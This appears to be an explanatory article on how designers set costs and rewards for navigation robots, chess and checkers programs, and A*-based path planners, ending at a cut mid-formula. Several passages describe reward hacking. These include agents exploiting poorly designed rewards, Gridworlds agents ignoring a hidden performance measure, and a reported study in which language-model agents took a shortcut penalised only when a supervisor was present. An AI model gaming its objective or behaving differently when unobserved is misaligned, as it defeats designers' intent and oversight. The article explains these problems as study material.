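# Objective specification in game-playing and navigation agents: how designers assign costs and rewards

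## Scores, costs and rewards: what an objective is

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Chess programs, warehouse robots and neural networks that play video games are all agents, and numbers determine what each of them does. A chess program compares scores for positions, a robot's route planner compares the costs of routes, and the training of a game-playing network favours behaviour that collects more reward. An agent's objective is the quantity that its search, planning or learning maximises or minimises. Objective specification means choosing the numbers that go into it.

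Even a flawless optimiser is limited by the quality of the measure it optimises, yet designing that measure gets less attention than the algorithms do. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) observe that writing on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its actions, often takes the reward as given. By their count, Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on the subject has four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no measure of performance already exists.

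### A robot, a goal and a puddle

This example uses a floor of fifteen cells to introduce the vocabulary. The robot starts at R, the goal is G, and there is a puddle at P.

```
.  .  .  .  .
R  .  P  .  G
.  .  .  .  .
```

A *state* is a complete description of the situation as the program represents it. Here the state is just the robot's cell, so there are fifteen states. The *actions* are moving up, down, left and right. A *transition* is the change of state that an action causes; a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. Unlike a route, it also covers cells that the robot would reach only by accident.

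The designer now adds a *cost* of 1 for every move and an extra cost p for entering the puddle. The straight route takes four moves, so it costs 4 + p. The shortest way round takes six moves, so it costs 6. If p is 1, the straight route costs 5 and the robot takes it. If p is 3, the straight route costs 7 and the robot goes round. If p is exactly 2, the routes tie, and the robot's choice depends on some detail of the code that nobody intended as a rule about puddles.

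The procedure is the same in all three cases, and the route changes only because the value of p does. A simple planner could list the possible routes, add up the costs along each and return the one with the lowest total. Real planners avoid listing every route and usually read their costs from a costmap, a grid that holds a cost for each cell.

A designer can separately alter an agent's optimisation procedure and the numbers it optimises. The procedure can also be a learning algorithm or a game search instead of a planner. A learning agent can start without knowing the transitions, try moves, record the numbers that follow, and shift its policy towards actions that led to better totals. With enough practice on a floor this small, it should settle on the planner's route. A game program searches through moves and replies. Where it cannot search to the end of the game, it uses an evaluation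 function, which is a formula or network that scores a position.

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, write a problem as P = ⟨D, O⟩, where D is the task domain (the starting state and the way actions change things) and O is the objective. O can be a reward or a goal, which is a description of the desired end state. On the puddle floor, the goal would be "the robot is in cell G", which doesn't include the puddle. In the simplest form of planning with goals, the best plan is the shortest one, which here goes through the water.

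Their definitions also distinguish two ways an objective can miss the behaviour the designer intends. An objective is misspecified if its best solutions do not produce that behaviour, and underspecified if it permits that behaviour and others equally. When p is 3, for example, the detours above and below the puddle both cost 6, which matters only if someone cares which side the robot takes. In a user study by Rani and colleagues, people without AI expertise specified rewards about as well as goals, although they strongly preferred goals. The tasks were small and intuitive, so the result probably has little bearing on tasks like driving.

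### Rewards, returns and expectations

A *reward* is a number that a learning agent receives after each step, and the agent is trained to make the total large. Multiplying every charge by −1 turns the puddle floor into a reward problem. Each move now earns −1, and the puddle earns a further −p. The straight route totals −4 − p and the detour totals −6, so whichever route had the smaller cost has the larger reward. The same holds beyond the grid, because minimising a sum is the same as maximising its negative. Knox and colleagues accordingly treat designing cost functions for planning and control as equivalent to designing rewards.

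The total for one run, from start to finish, is the *return*. In symbols:

G(τ) = Σ R(s, a, s′)

The letter τ (tau) stands for a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in the run. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′, and Σ adds up these rewards over every step.

The landing state appears in the formula because the same action can turn out differently. Suppose that entering the puddle soaks the robot three times in ten, at a cost of 5, and otherwise does nothing. (The state must now record whether the robot is soaked.) The straight route then returns −4 on most runs and −9 on the unlucky ones. To judge a policy, and not just one lucky or unlucky run of it, the designer takes the average:

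J(π) = E[G(τ)]

Here π is the policy and E is the expected value, the average over all the runs the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. For the straight route, J is 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × (−9) = −5.5. The detour scores −6 every time, so the straight route has the higher J even with soakings counted. Engineers can't observe J directly, so they estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns.

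Different fields arrived at these quantities separately and gave them different names, which Knox and colleagues collect:

| Field | Total for a whole run | Number for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | return | reward |
| Motion planning | −1 × cost | −1 × cost |
| Control theory | −1 × cost | −1 × cost |
| Utility theory | utility | no separate name |
| Evolutionary algorithms | fitness | no separate name |
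| Optimisation | objective | no separate name |

They add "score" and "performance metric" without assigning either to a field, though "score" is the usual word in game programming. The terms are not always equivalent. For instance, fitness may be the mean of a few runs, whereas J is a true expectation.

A cost is equivalent to a reward only if the designer reverses its sign. If an engineer passed the planner's positive costs unchanged to a program that maximises reward, the program would receive a reward of 1 for every move and an additional p for every splash. The best policy would then be to drive in and out of the puddle for as long as the run lasted.

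Knox points out in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that rescaling all the rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. Doubling every number on the puddle floor, for example, doesn't change how policies rank. Adding a constant to every step can change the ranking in a task that ends at a goal, because longer runs collect the constant more often. If 2 is added to each step of the puddle problem, an ordinary move earns +1, so reaching the goal only stops the agent from collecting more reward.

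The designer must also set a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. It multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. It too can change the route. With a guaranteed surcharge of 1.5 for entering the puddle and no discounting, the straight route returns −5.5 and beats the detour's −6. With γ = 0.9, the straight route returns about −4.79 and the detour about −4.69, so the robot takes the detour. Discounting favours the detour because its two extra moves come at the end, where they are discounted most, while the puddle surcharge comes early. Knox's own example has two loops, one that gives a reward of 1 immediately and one that gives 2 a step later. The second loop is better only when γ is above 0.5.

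The discount factor, γ, can also belong to either the objective or the procedure. Knox distinguishes the problem's γ, which helps define which policy is best, from the learning algorithm's γ, which engineers lower to keep training stable. An algorithm with a lower γ than its problem optimises something slightly different from the stated objective. For tasks that end, Knox recommends no discounting in the problem's definition, partly because a plain sum of rewards is easier for a person to read.

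### What the designer wants, what the judge measures, what the program optimises

Suppose the robot carries parcels across a lobby. The owner wants them delivered promptly and intact, without water tracked over the floor, and would probably think of further conditions if something went wrong. To judge the robot, the owner might count, over a week, the parcels that arrive dry within a minute, which leaves out the water on the floor. The planner minimises the number of moves plus a penalty for crossing the puddle, a total that doesn't include parcels at all.

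In some tasks these three things are nearly the same. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), describes chess and shortest-path problems as tasks that come with an objective built in. Driving has no built-in objective, and a car designed only for safety would stay in the garage. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of progress, and how much braking passengers should tolerate. The textbook uses the term "value alignment problem" for the difficulty of making the machine's objective agree with people's true preferences.

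In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) deliberately built the gap between reward and intent into a set of test environments. The environments are grids of at most ten by ten cells, with the same four moves, a reward of −1 per step and, in several of them, +50 for reaching a goal. The experimenters also keep a *performance function*, hidden from the agent, which measures what they actually want. In one environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The visible reward counts only steps and arrival, so it favours a short path that pushes the box where the agent can never retrieve it. The performance function subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, which makes a longer path better. Two learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, learned to optimise the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the performance function. Leike and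 colleagues expected this because neither agent had any mechanism for handling a score it never received.

People also wrote the hidden function. Under it, a robot that stands still for the full hundred steps scores −100, far worse than one that reaches the goal but ruins the box on the way, even though standing still harms nothing. Leike and colleagues say that outside a test suite, the true performance function isn't written down and exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for.

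The two scores still differ for newer systems. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of these floors. On one floor, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to behave the same way whether or not the supervisor is there. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one, out of roughly 40 for each. This is good evidence that one run can earn two very different scores, but weaker evidence that the model was pursuing the visible reward, because the prompts described neither the objective nor the rewards. On a different floor, where a boat should complete laps, Çağatan and Zhao did state the task to one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well short of the maximum of about 45.

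### Scoring outcomes instead of methods

The usual advice on choosing costs and rewards comes from an earlier edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* (2009). In its example, a vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift does best by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. A better measure awards a point for each clean square at each moment. The general rule is to base the measure on what one wants in the environment, not on how one thinks the agent should behave. The measure should also not depend on the agent's assessment of its own work, since the agent could then get a perfect score by wrongly rating that work as perfect.

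Sutton and Barto give almost the same advice, as Knox and colleagues note. They also suggest putting knowledge of good methods in the learner's initial policy, or in its initial estimates of how much return each state leads to, rather than in the objective. The learner can correct a bad starting point through experience, but not a bad objective, because it uses the objective to tell better from worse.

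The puddle floor, without its puddle, shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the designer tries to help by giving a reward of 1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for other moves. Knox uses this as an example of a misaligned reward. The return is the number of moves towards the goal, and a robot can make more of those by backing away and approaching again. Going straight to the goal gives a return of 4, while shuttling back and forth and arriving on the hundredth move gives 52. A penalty of 1 for every move that does *not* approach the goal would stop the shuttling, but it works only while the goal stays put and the designer is right about which moves lead there. A flat reward of −1 per step does not depend on either condition. The return is then minus the time taken, which is what the designer cared about, and finding the way is left to the procedure.

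Designers still break this rule, often for an understandable reason. A learner that moves at random on a large floor may almost never reach the goal, and until it does, a reward of −1 per step gives it no way to tell which direction is better. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards to guide it, a practice known as reward shaping. Knox and colleagues allow exceptions that someone has thought through and can justify. They also acknowledge that the line between an outcome and a hint is not always clear when nobody has written down the true objective. For example, the puddle's extra cost penalizes a location, although the owner's concern is keeping the parcel dry. A robot with a waterproof lid would therefore take the longer route unnecessarily.

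The rule also doesn't determine which outcomes are better. *Intelligent Agents* describes two vacuum cleaners that keep the floor equally clean on average, one by doing a mediocre job all day and the other by cleaning energetically between long breaks. A measure of average cleanliness scores them equally. If the owner prefers one, the designer also has to assign a number to that preference.

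## How game programs score positions

The rules of chess define a win, a draw and a loss, but the result comes only at the end of the game, and a program has to choose its moves before then. It therefore uses an evaluation function to score positions. The programmer chooses the numbers in that function, much as the designer of a navigation agent chooses the penalty for entering a puddle.

### Exact values and estimates

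Shannon (1950) explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that every chess position has an exact value, because chess has no dice or hidden cards. The value is +1 if White can force a win, −1 if Black can force one, and 0 if each side can force at least a draw. A program that could compute these values would only need to look one move ahead and choose a move that led to the best value for its side. This works in Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, where a short calculation on the pile sizes separates won positions from lost ones. Shannon mentions a machine that already played Nim perfectly.

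He thought that chess probably has no such shortcut, and he showed that computing the values by brute force is infeasible. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 1,000 ways to play one move by White and a reply by Black. A game lasts about 40 moves on each side, which makes 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible games. A machine that examined one game every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A dictionary giving the right move for every position would need about 10⁴³ entries.

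Shannon's alternative was an approximate score, which he thought had the advantage of taking many values instead of three. Suppose White can force a win in two positions, but is a queen ahead in one and only a pawn ahead in the other. Both positions have an exact value of +1, so a perfect player would have no reason to prefer either. For a player who makes mistakes, the first win is easy and the second may be very difficult, and an approximate score can reflect that difference.

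### Shannon's formula

Shannon offered an evaluation function as an illustration. With Δ (delta) standing for White's count minus Black's, it is

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

P in f(P) is the position, while ΔP is the difference in pawns. A positive total favours White.

| Letters | What they count | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| K | kings | 200 |
| Q | queens | 9 |
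| R | rooks | 5 |
| B, N | bishops and knights | 3 |
| P | pawns | 1 |
| D, S, I | doubled, backward and isolated pawns | −0.5 |
| M | legal moves available (mobility) | 0.1 |

Doubled pawns are pawns of the same colour on the same file, or column. An isolated pawn has no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file, and a backward pawn has fallen behind its neighbours and can't safely catch up. All three are hard to defend, so programs give them a negative weight.

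Suppose White is a knight up and two pawns down, has one more doubled pawn than Black, and has five more legal moves. Every other term cancels, so the score is

f(P) = 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

The program would therefore rate this position the same as one in which White has an extra pawn and everything else is level.

The king's weight of 200 lets the formula account for checkmate. Both kings stay on the board in a legal game, so the term matters only when the program treats a mated king as captured. As Shannon said, any weight would work if it were larger than the total the other terms could produce. Even a side that promoted all eight pawns to queens would have only 103 points of material, and mobility could add perhaps 20 more, so 200 is large enough. With a weight of 50, a program could score a position with enough extra queens higher than a checkmate.

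The piece values came from chess players' rules of thumb, while Shannon described the 0.5 and 0.1 weights as his own rough estimates. With a mobility weight of 0.1, ten extra legal moves are worth a pawn. If one line of play wins a pawn and another gains eight legal moves, the formula scores the pawn higher, by 1.0 to 0.8. Raising the mobility weight above 0.125 reverses the choice. At 0.15, for example, the eight moves are worth 1.2, so the program gives up the pawn for them. Shannon noted that a programmer could very easily change a machine's style of play by altering such coefficients.

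Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, checked some of these ideas against tournament games between masters. He scored each kind of position by subtracting Black's wins from White's and dividing by the total number of games. On that scale, a one-pawn advantage at move 20 was worth +0.27 when White had it and −0.21 when Black did. These figures rest on few games, because either side had won material by move 20 in only 98 of the 350 games. When material was still level, results improved almost linearly with a lead in mobility. But classifying games as wins, draws or losses from material and mobility together gave the wrong result 55% of the time. Slater attributed part of this error to the players, who often failed to win winning positions.

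### Choosing a move when the opponent replies

The program can't just head for the position with the highest score, because the opponent would have to cooperate. Shannon's procedure, now known as minimax, assumes instead that Black will always choose the reply that is worst for White. In the simplest version, the program lists White's legal moves, lists Black's replies to each, and scores all the resulting positions. It keeps the lowest score under each white move and then plays the move whose lowest score is highest. In symbols, White chooses the move Mᵢ that achieves

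max over i of [ min over j of f(Mᵢⱼ Mᵢ P) ]

where Mᵢⱼ is Black's jth reply to Mᵢ, and Mᵢⱼ Mᵢ P is the position after both moves.

In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to score. The lowest scores under the three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move, and +1 becomes the value of the current position. A deeper search starts from the last positions and works back to the current one, taking the minimum where Black is to move and the maximum where White is.

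Plain minimax uses only the order of the scores. If the three minima were +100, −2 and −1, White would still play the first move. On the puddle floor, routes were compared by average return, so a larger penalty for a soaking could change the best route even though a soaking was already the worst outcome. A minimax program needs an evaluation function that ranks positions correctly, but an agent that averages over chance outcomes also needs the differences between scores to be right.

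The search grows about a thousandfold with each extra pair of moves. Three moves by each side lead to about 10⁹ positions. Shannon's imagined machine would have needed over 16 minutes to search them at a microsecond each, a speed he thought very optimistic. Stockfish 18, a version of the strongest current chess program, can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to its release notes. At that rate it could search Shannon's 10⁹ in two seconds, but 10¹²⁰ is still far too many to search. The search always stops before the end of the game, and the program then has to rely on the score.

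### Exchanges and horizons

Counting pieces gives badly wrong scores in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen takes Black's queen, the formula puts White nine points ahead until Black recaptures on the next move. A search that stopped after the first capture would score the position nine points too high for White.

Shannon thought it better to search until the position became *quiescent*, meaning that no captures or other violent moves were pending, than to add terms for exchanges in progress. He proposed a test, g(P), which equals 1 if, for example, a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, or a piece has more attackers than defenders. The program would search at least two moves ahead, then continue while g(P) was 1, up to a limit of about ten moves. The evaluation function could then mainly score advantages that outlast the lines searched, such as a sound pawn formation,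 because the search would handle forks and discovered attacks.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, used a similar rule in a checkers program he described in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959. He measured search depth in *plies*, where one ply is a move by one side. The program normally looked at least three plies ahead and went further if the last move was a jump (a capture), the next move would be a jump, or a player could offer an exchange. From the fifth ply on, it stopped as soon as no jump was available. It never went past 20 plies because it ran out of memory at that depth.

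A program that keeps searching until it reaches a quiet position can still miss threats that develop slowly. Suppose White has a trapped bishop, and Black needs several moves to win it. If the search reaches the capture, White's best score is −3. But White can first give away a pawn with a check that Black has to answer. This pushes the capture of the bishop past the end of the search, where the last position looks quiet and the score is −1. Minimax chooses −1 over −3, so White gives up the pawn, loses the bishop anyway, and ends up at −4. Programmers call this the horizon effect. The search makes the error worse because it compares every available delay and picks the one that gives up the least material while keeping the larger loss out of view.

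A deeper search moves the horizon further away. Shannon also wanted a second test to choose which moves to explore, so that the program would search checks and captures deeply and pointless moves hardly at all. Modern programs are extremely selective. Stockfish's FAQ estimates that version 15.1, at a nominal depth of 50 plies, considered about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves available per position. It searched important lines, such as those with checks, beyond the nominal depth. As a result of this selectivity, it could miss a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth, because the first move of the mate looked bad and the program discarded it.

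### Samuel's checkers program

Shannon suggested that a higher-level program might adjust the coefficients based on game results, although the methods he knew of did not seem practical. Samuel found a method that worked for checkers.

In checkers, a player who can't move loses. Samuel's program tested for this directly. Otherwise, its evaluation function started with the difference in pieces between the two sides. It valued a king and an ordinary man in the ratio three to two, so the program would trade three men for two kings, or the reverse, if that gained it a positional advantage. Samuel also supplied 38 terms that he thought might matter. The program used 16 at a time, set their weights and signs itself, and replaced terms that seemed useless with others from the list.

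To learn, the program looked ahead from the new position after each move and compared the resulting score with the one it had saved for its previous position. If the later, better-informed score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the terms that had raised the earlier score and less to those that had lowered it. One copy of the program, Alpha, made these adjustments during play. A second copy, Beta, kept its evaluation function fixed throughout each game and adopted Alpha's when Alpha did well enough.

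In a first series of 28 games, the learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point. Samuel made the adjustments more cautious and ran a second series. After 13 or 14 games, the program's adjustments showed that many terms had started with the wrong sign. The program eventually played a better-than-average game, but Samuel warned that he had run too few games to show that the procedure was completely stable or would always find the best weights.

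Samuel didn't let the program change the piece-advantage term. The learning procedure only made scores agree with later scores, and as Samuel pointed out in a footnote, the program could achieve this by counting the squares on the board. That score would never change during a game, so it would be useless for choosing moves. Including the fixed piece-advantage term ruled out this solution.

The experimenter also had to set the sign of the piece term. According to Samuel, reversing it makes the program play give-away checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning then only makes the program better at losing them. Looking further ahead would have the same effect. Adjusting the other weights would not correct the mistake, because they are adjusted to support the piece term, whatever its sign. Samuel therefore described the sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's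 task.

A different problem appeared when the program was winning. Two kings against one king is a win from practically every position. Once the program had stored enough of these positions with their winning scores, every move led to another winning position, and the scores did not favor the move that finished the game. Samuel gave the program what he called a *sense of direction* by slightly reducing the size of a score each time the search passed it back by one ply.

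Suppose a program scores a win at 20, minus 0.1 for each ply needed to reach it. A win three plies away then scores 19.7 and a win nine plies away scores 19.1, so the program chooses the quicker one. For the losing side, the scores are −19.7 and −19.1, so it prefers the slower loss, which gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake. A discount factor also makes a program prefer quicker wins and slower losses. If the program instead subtracted 0.1 per ply from every score, including losses, the two losses would score −20.3 and −20.9, and it would prefer the quicker loss. Samuel reported that several of his early attempts at learning failed because he had not properly accounted for this.

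Stockfish uses almost the same method. Programmers have computed exact results for endgames with few pieces and stored them in *tablebases*, a small part of the dictionary that Shannon thought impossible. When Stockfish finds a forced way into a winning tablebase position, it displays a score of 200 minus 0.01 for each ply needed to get there, so a score of 199.50 means the position is 50 plies away.

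### From hand-set weights to neural networks

For decades, chess programmers kept Shannon's weighted sum, added terms to it and looked for better weights. They usually adjusted the weights by hand and played many games to see whether the program had improved. The alternative was to copy strong players. In 1988, the team behind the chess machine Deep Thought used 868 grandmaster games to adjust its weights so that it would choose the grandmaster's move as often as possible. Agreement with grandmasters is only a stand-in for winning, so researchers who later tuned a software version of Deep Thought this way tested the result in 500-game matches against a fixed opponent. About a week of automatic tuning from scratch recovered 98% of the evaluation function's performance.

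Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Its evaluation function gave values to roughly 8,000 patterns, ranging from a piece on a particular square to complicated arrangements of several pieces. The team set most of the values by hand and used automated tools to check or tune some of the others. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2001) lists the "complex evaluation function" as one of several reasons for the victory, alongside special-purpose chips, parallel search and a strong emphasis on searching important lines more deeply. The match therefore can't show how much the 8,000 values contributed.

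Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, also began with hand-written terms. In August 2020, its developers added a neural network as a second way of scoring positions. They removed the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, released in 2024, which made the program, in the words of the release notes, "fully neural network-based".

The network is an NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), a type that Yu Nasu first proposed for shogi (Japanese chess) in 2018. Its inputs record which pieces stand on which squares. A chess move changes only a few of these inputs, so the program can adjust the sums in the first and largest layer instead of recomputing them all. As a result, Stockfish can score a position on an ordinary processor in less than the microsecond that Shannon thought very optimistic.

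People no longer decide what a doubled pawn is worth, but they still decide what information the network receives. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, removed some of these as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Version 16.1 had introduced a second, smaller network to score lopsided positions quickly, but version 19 dropped it because it did poorly in some of them. Training doesn't require the networks to form anything like a player's concept of a weak pawn, though they might.

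### How Stockfish's network learns its scores

Stockfish's network learns from positions scored by another program. According to the notes for Stockfish 18, the data included more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program whose networks, like those of DeepMind's AlphaZero, learn from the results of games against themselves. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored them all with a strong Leela network. Leela's networks are much larger and usually need a graphics processor. Stockfish's network learns to approximate their scores but is small enough to use millions of times a second.

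For each position, the training code has Leela's score and the result of the game that the position came from. It first converts Leela's score into an expected result, p, between 0 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. It converts the score from Stockfish's own network in the same way, giving q. It then mixes Leela's opinion with the actual result, t, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss:

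target = λp + (1 − λ)t

λ sets how much weight Leela's estimate p gets, and the developers can change it gradually during training. If p is 0.80, the game was a draw and λ is 0.7, the target is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Training adjusts the network to reduce the gap between q and the target. The code raises this gap to a power so that large errors count for more, and the developers can also penalize an overestimate more than an equally large underestimate.

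Either part of the training target can be misleading, because Leela can misjudge a position and the result of a game may depend on a blunder 30 moves later. Fitting the target more closely also doesn't guarantee better play, since the network's errors matter most in positions where they change the move it chooses. Stockfish's training documentation therefore describes a script that plays matches between candidate networks and ranks them by the results. This lets the developers select networks by a measure much closer to what they want than the training target is.

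Even the selected network makes mistakes that a deeper search can't easily correct. Some occur in *fortresses*, positions in which a side with less material can hold out indefinitely. The stronger side's score may stay several points ahead however long the search continues, although that side makes no progress. Stockfish 18 adjusts the network's scores during a search, using patterns found in that search. According to the release notes, this and other refinements help the program handle fortresses much better.

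### What a score of +1.00 means

Chess programs traditionally displayed their scores in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The score from Stockfish's neural network depends less directly on material, so the developers redefined it in version 15.1, released in December 2022. A score of +1.00 now means that Stockfish has a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Nearly all the other games are draws, so if a win counts as one point and a draw as half, the side with +1.00 can expect about 0.75 points per game. A score of 0.00 means that the two sides have equal chances, and between two copies of Stockfish, a draw is almost certain.

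A single number can't always describe a position's likely results. An expected result of 0.5 could mean a certain draw or a wild position that each side wins half the time, and a player who has to win the last game of a match would much prefer the second. AlphaZero and the early Leela networks gave both positions the same value because they counted a draw as half a win, as LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains. Since July 2019, Leela's networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. Stockfish can also display the three chances, but it calculates them from its score and a statistical model of its own games.

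That model depends on the conditions of those games. The curves in Stockfish's FAQ come from games between copies of the program, with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move for each side. The chances of a win, draw or loss at a given score also change as the game goes on. An earlier version of Stockfish's *WDL model* set the 50% point at move 32, while the *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer* needs the total value of the pieces left on the board to calculate percentages.

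The chess site Lichess uses a much flatter curve. A forum question, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes its formula for turning centipawns, c, into a winning percentage:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1)

At 100 centipawns, the formula gives about 59%. It gives 50% for a level position, so it seems to count draws as half a win and should be compared with Stockfish's 75% rather than its 50% chance of winning. Slater's figure for masters falls in between, since his value of +0.27 for White's extra pawn at move 20 corresponds to about 64% of the available points. His figure describes a real pawn, which Stockfish's +1.00 no longer does, so the two aren't strictly comparable. A person who sees +1.00 and expects to win half the time is relying on a figure that Stockfish's developers calibrated for games between two copies of Stockfish.

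## How path planners put a price on movement

A path planner looks for the route with the lowest total cost between two places on a map. It has no opponent, so unlike a chess program it can usually search all the way to the goal. Large maps make this search difficult. The puddle floor has 15 cells, but a building mapped at 5 cm resolution has 400 cells per square metre, and the number of possible routes across even one room is enormous.

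### How A* finds the cheapest route

Many planners use A* (pronounced "A star"), an algorithm that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. It gives each cell it reaches a score:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the cost of the lowest-cost route found so far from the start to cell s. The heuristic, h(s), estimates the remaining cost from s to the goal, so f(s) estimates the total cost of a route through s. The planner keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly removes the cell with the lowest f, calculates g for the neighbouring cells, and adds those neighbours to the list. It stops when the cell it removes is the goal.

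Suppose the puddle's extra cost is 3, so entering it costs 4 in all. A suitable heuristic is the number of moves to the goal, ignoring the puddle.

1. The start has g = 0 and h = 4. The planner explores it and reaches three cells. The one on the right has f = 1 + 3 = 4, and the ones above and below have f = 1 + 5 = 6.
2. The planner explores the cell on the right. The puddle gets f = 5 + 2 = 7, and the cells on either side of the straight route get f = 2 + 4 = 6.
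3. The lowest score is now 6, so the puddle stays on the list and the planner follows the detour. Each further move adds 1 to g and takes 1 from h, which keeps f at 6.
4. The planner takes the goal off the list with a total of 6. It never explores the puddle.

This route is certain to have the lowest cost if h never overestimates the remaining cost. Researchers call such a heuristic *admissible*. Suppose A* took the goal off the list with a total of 6 while a route with a total of 5 existed. Some cell on that route would still be on the list with the correct g. Its h couldn't exceed the true remaining cost, so its f would be at most 5, and A* would have taken it off before the goal. Counting moves is admissible here because every move costs at least 1 and the puddle only adds to that.

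A heuristic of 0 everywhere is also admissible. A* then explores cells in order of their cost from the start, which makes it the same as Dijkstra's algorithm, an older method. It usually explores more cells than A* with a more informative heuristic, but finds a route of the same cost.

Engineers can speed up the search by multiplying h by a weight greater than 1. With a weight of 2, the puddle scores 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 and the cells that begin the detour score 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, so the planner goes through the water and returns a route that costs 7 instead of 6. It explores four cells before it takes the goal off the list, while ordinary A* explores between six and thirteen, depending on how it breaks ties. If h is admissible, the route costs at most the weight times the lowest possible cost. EasyNav, an open-source navigation package, has a setting called heuristic_scale that appears to be a weight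 of this kind and defaults to 1.0.

The robot in this example goes through the puddle even though nobody changed the penalty for entering it. The weight is part of the search procedure, but anyone watching the robot would probably conclude that the penalty was too low.

Admissibility also restricts how designers set costs. Suppose a warehouse manager wants robots to use a marked lane and lowers the cost of its cells from 1 to 0.5. A heuristic that assumes 1 per cell then overestimates the cost of travel along the lane, and A* may miss the lowest-cost route. Keeping the lane at 1 and raising every other cell to 2 expresses the same preference and keeps the heuristic admissible.

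### From sensor readings to a costmap

Nav2 is widely used open-source navigation software for robots, built on a collection of robotics software called ROS (Robot Operating System). It stores its prices in a costmap, where each cell holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Marder-Eppstein, in *cost_values.hpp*, gave names to five of these values:

| Value | Name in the code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | NO_INFORMATION | the cell's contents are unknown |
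| 254 | LETHAL_OBSTACLE | an obstacle occupies the cell |
| 253 | INSCRIBED_INFLATED_OBSTACLE | a robot centred here would hit an obstacle, whichever way it faced |
| 252 | MAX_NON_OBSTACLE | the highest cost of a cell that isn't an obstacle |
| 0 | FREE_SPACE | no extra charge |

A laser scanner or depth camera detects points on obstacles. The obstacle layer, one of several in the costmap, assigns a cost of 254 to the cells containing those points. The inflation layer then spreads costs outwards from those cells, so that a planner can treat the robot as a single point and still account for its width.

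The inflation layer uses the robot's inscribed radius, r, which is the radius of the largest circle around the robot's centre that fits inside its outline. Cells within r of an obstacle get 253. Beyond that, at a distance d from the nearest obstacle, the formula is

cost = 252 · e^(−k(d − r))

and the software drops the fraction. The number k sets how fast the cost falls. A larger k makes cells cheaper, which is easy to get backwards because the setting is called cost_scaling_factor. The costs stop at an outer limit, the inflation radius. Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* lists defaults of 10 for k and 0.55 m for the inflation radius.

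For a round robot with r = 0.20 m, the formula gives these costs:

| Distance from the obstacle | k = 10 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 152 | 216 |
| 0.30 m | 92 | 186 |
| 0.40 m | 34 | 138 |
| 0.50 m | 12 | 102 |

With k = 3, the cost is still 88 at 0.55 m. If the engineer keeps the default inflation radius, the cost then drops to 0 within about one cell. An engineer who lowers k therefore usually needs to widen the inflation radius as well.

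The ROS Wiki's old *Inflation Costmap Plugin* page gives the same formula but sets the inscribed value at 254, which would make the multiplier 253. The source code uses 253 and 252. Marder-Eppstein and Lu wrote the formula this way in *inflation_layer.hpp* for an older release, and Nav2's 2026 rewrite of that file kept it. The wiki's figure would change a cell's cost by at most 1, but anyone who copied it into a collision check would confuse cells near an obstacle with the obstacle itself.

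If inflation from two obstacles reaches the same cell, the code keeps the higher cost instead of adding the two. A cell halfway between two walls therefore has the same cost as a cell at that distance from a single wall. Engineers can also write costs into the map for reasons unrelated to obstacles. The ROS Wiki gives the example of an area of a building that a robot should try to avoid. Someone could mark a puddle in Nav2 the same way.

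### A narrow route and a clear one

A costmap value is not yet the price of a move, because the planner also has to charge for distance. One way to combine them is to charge

1 + w · c/252

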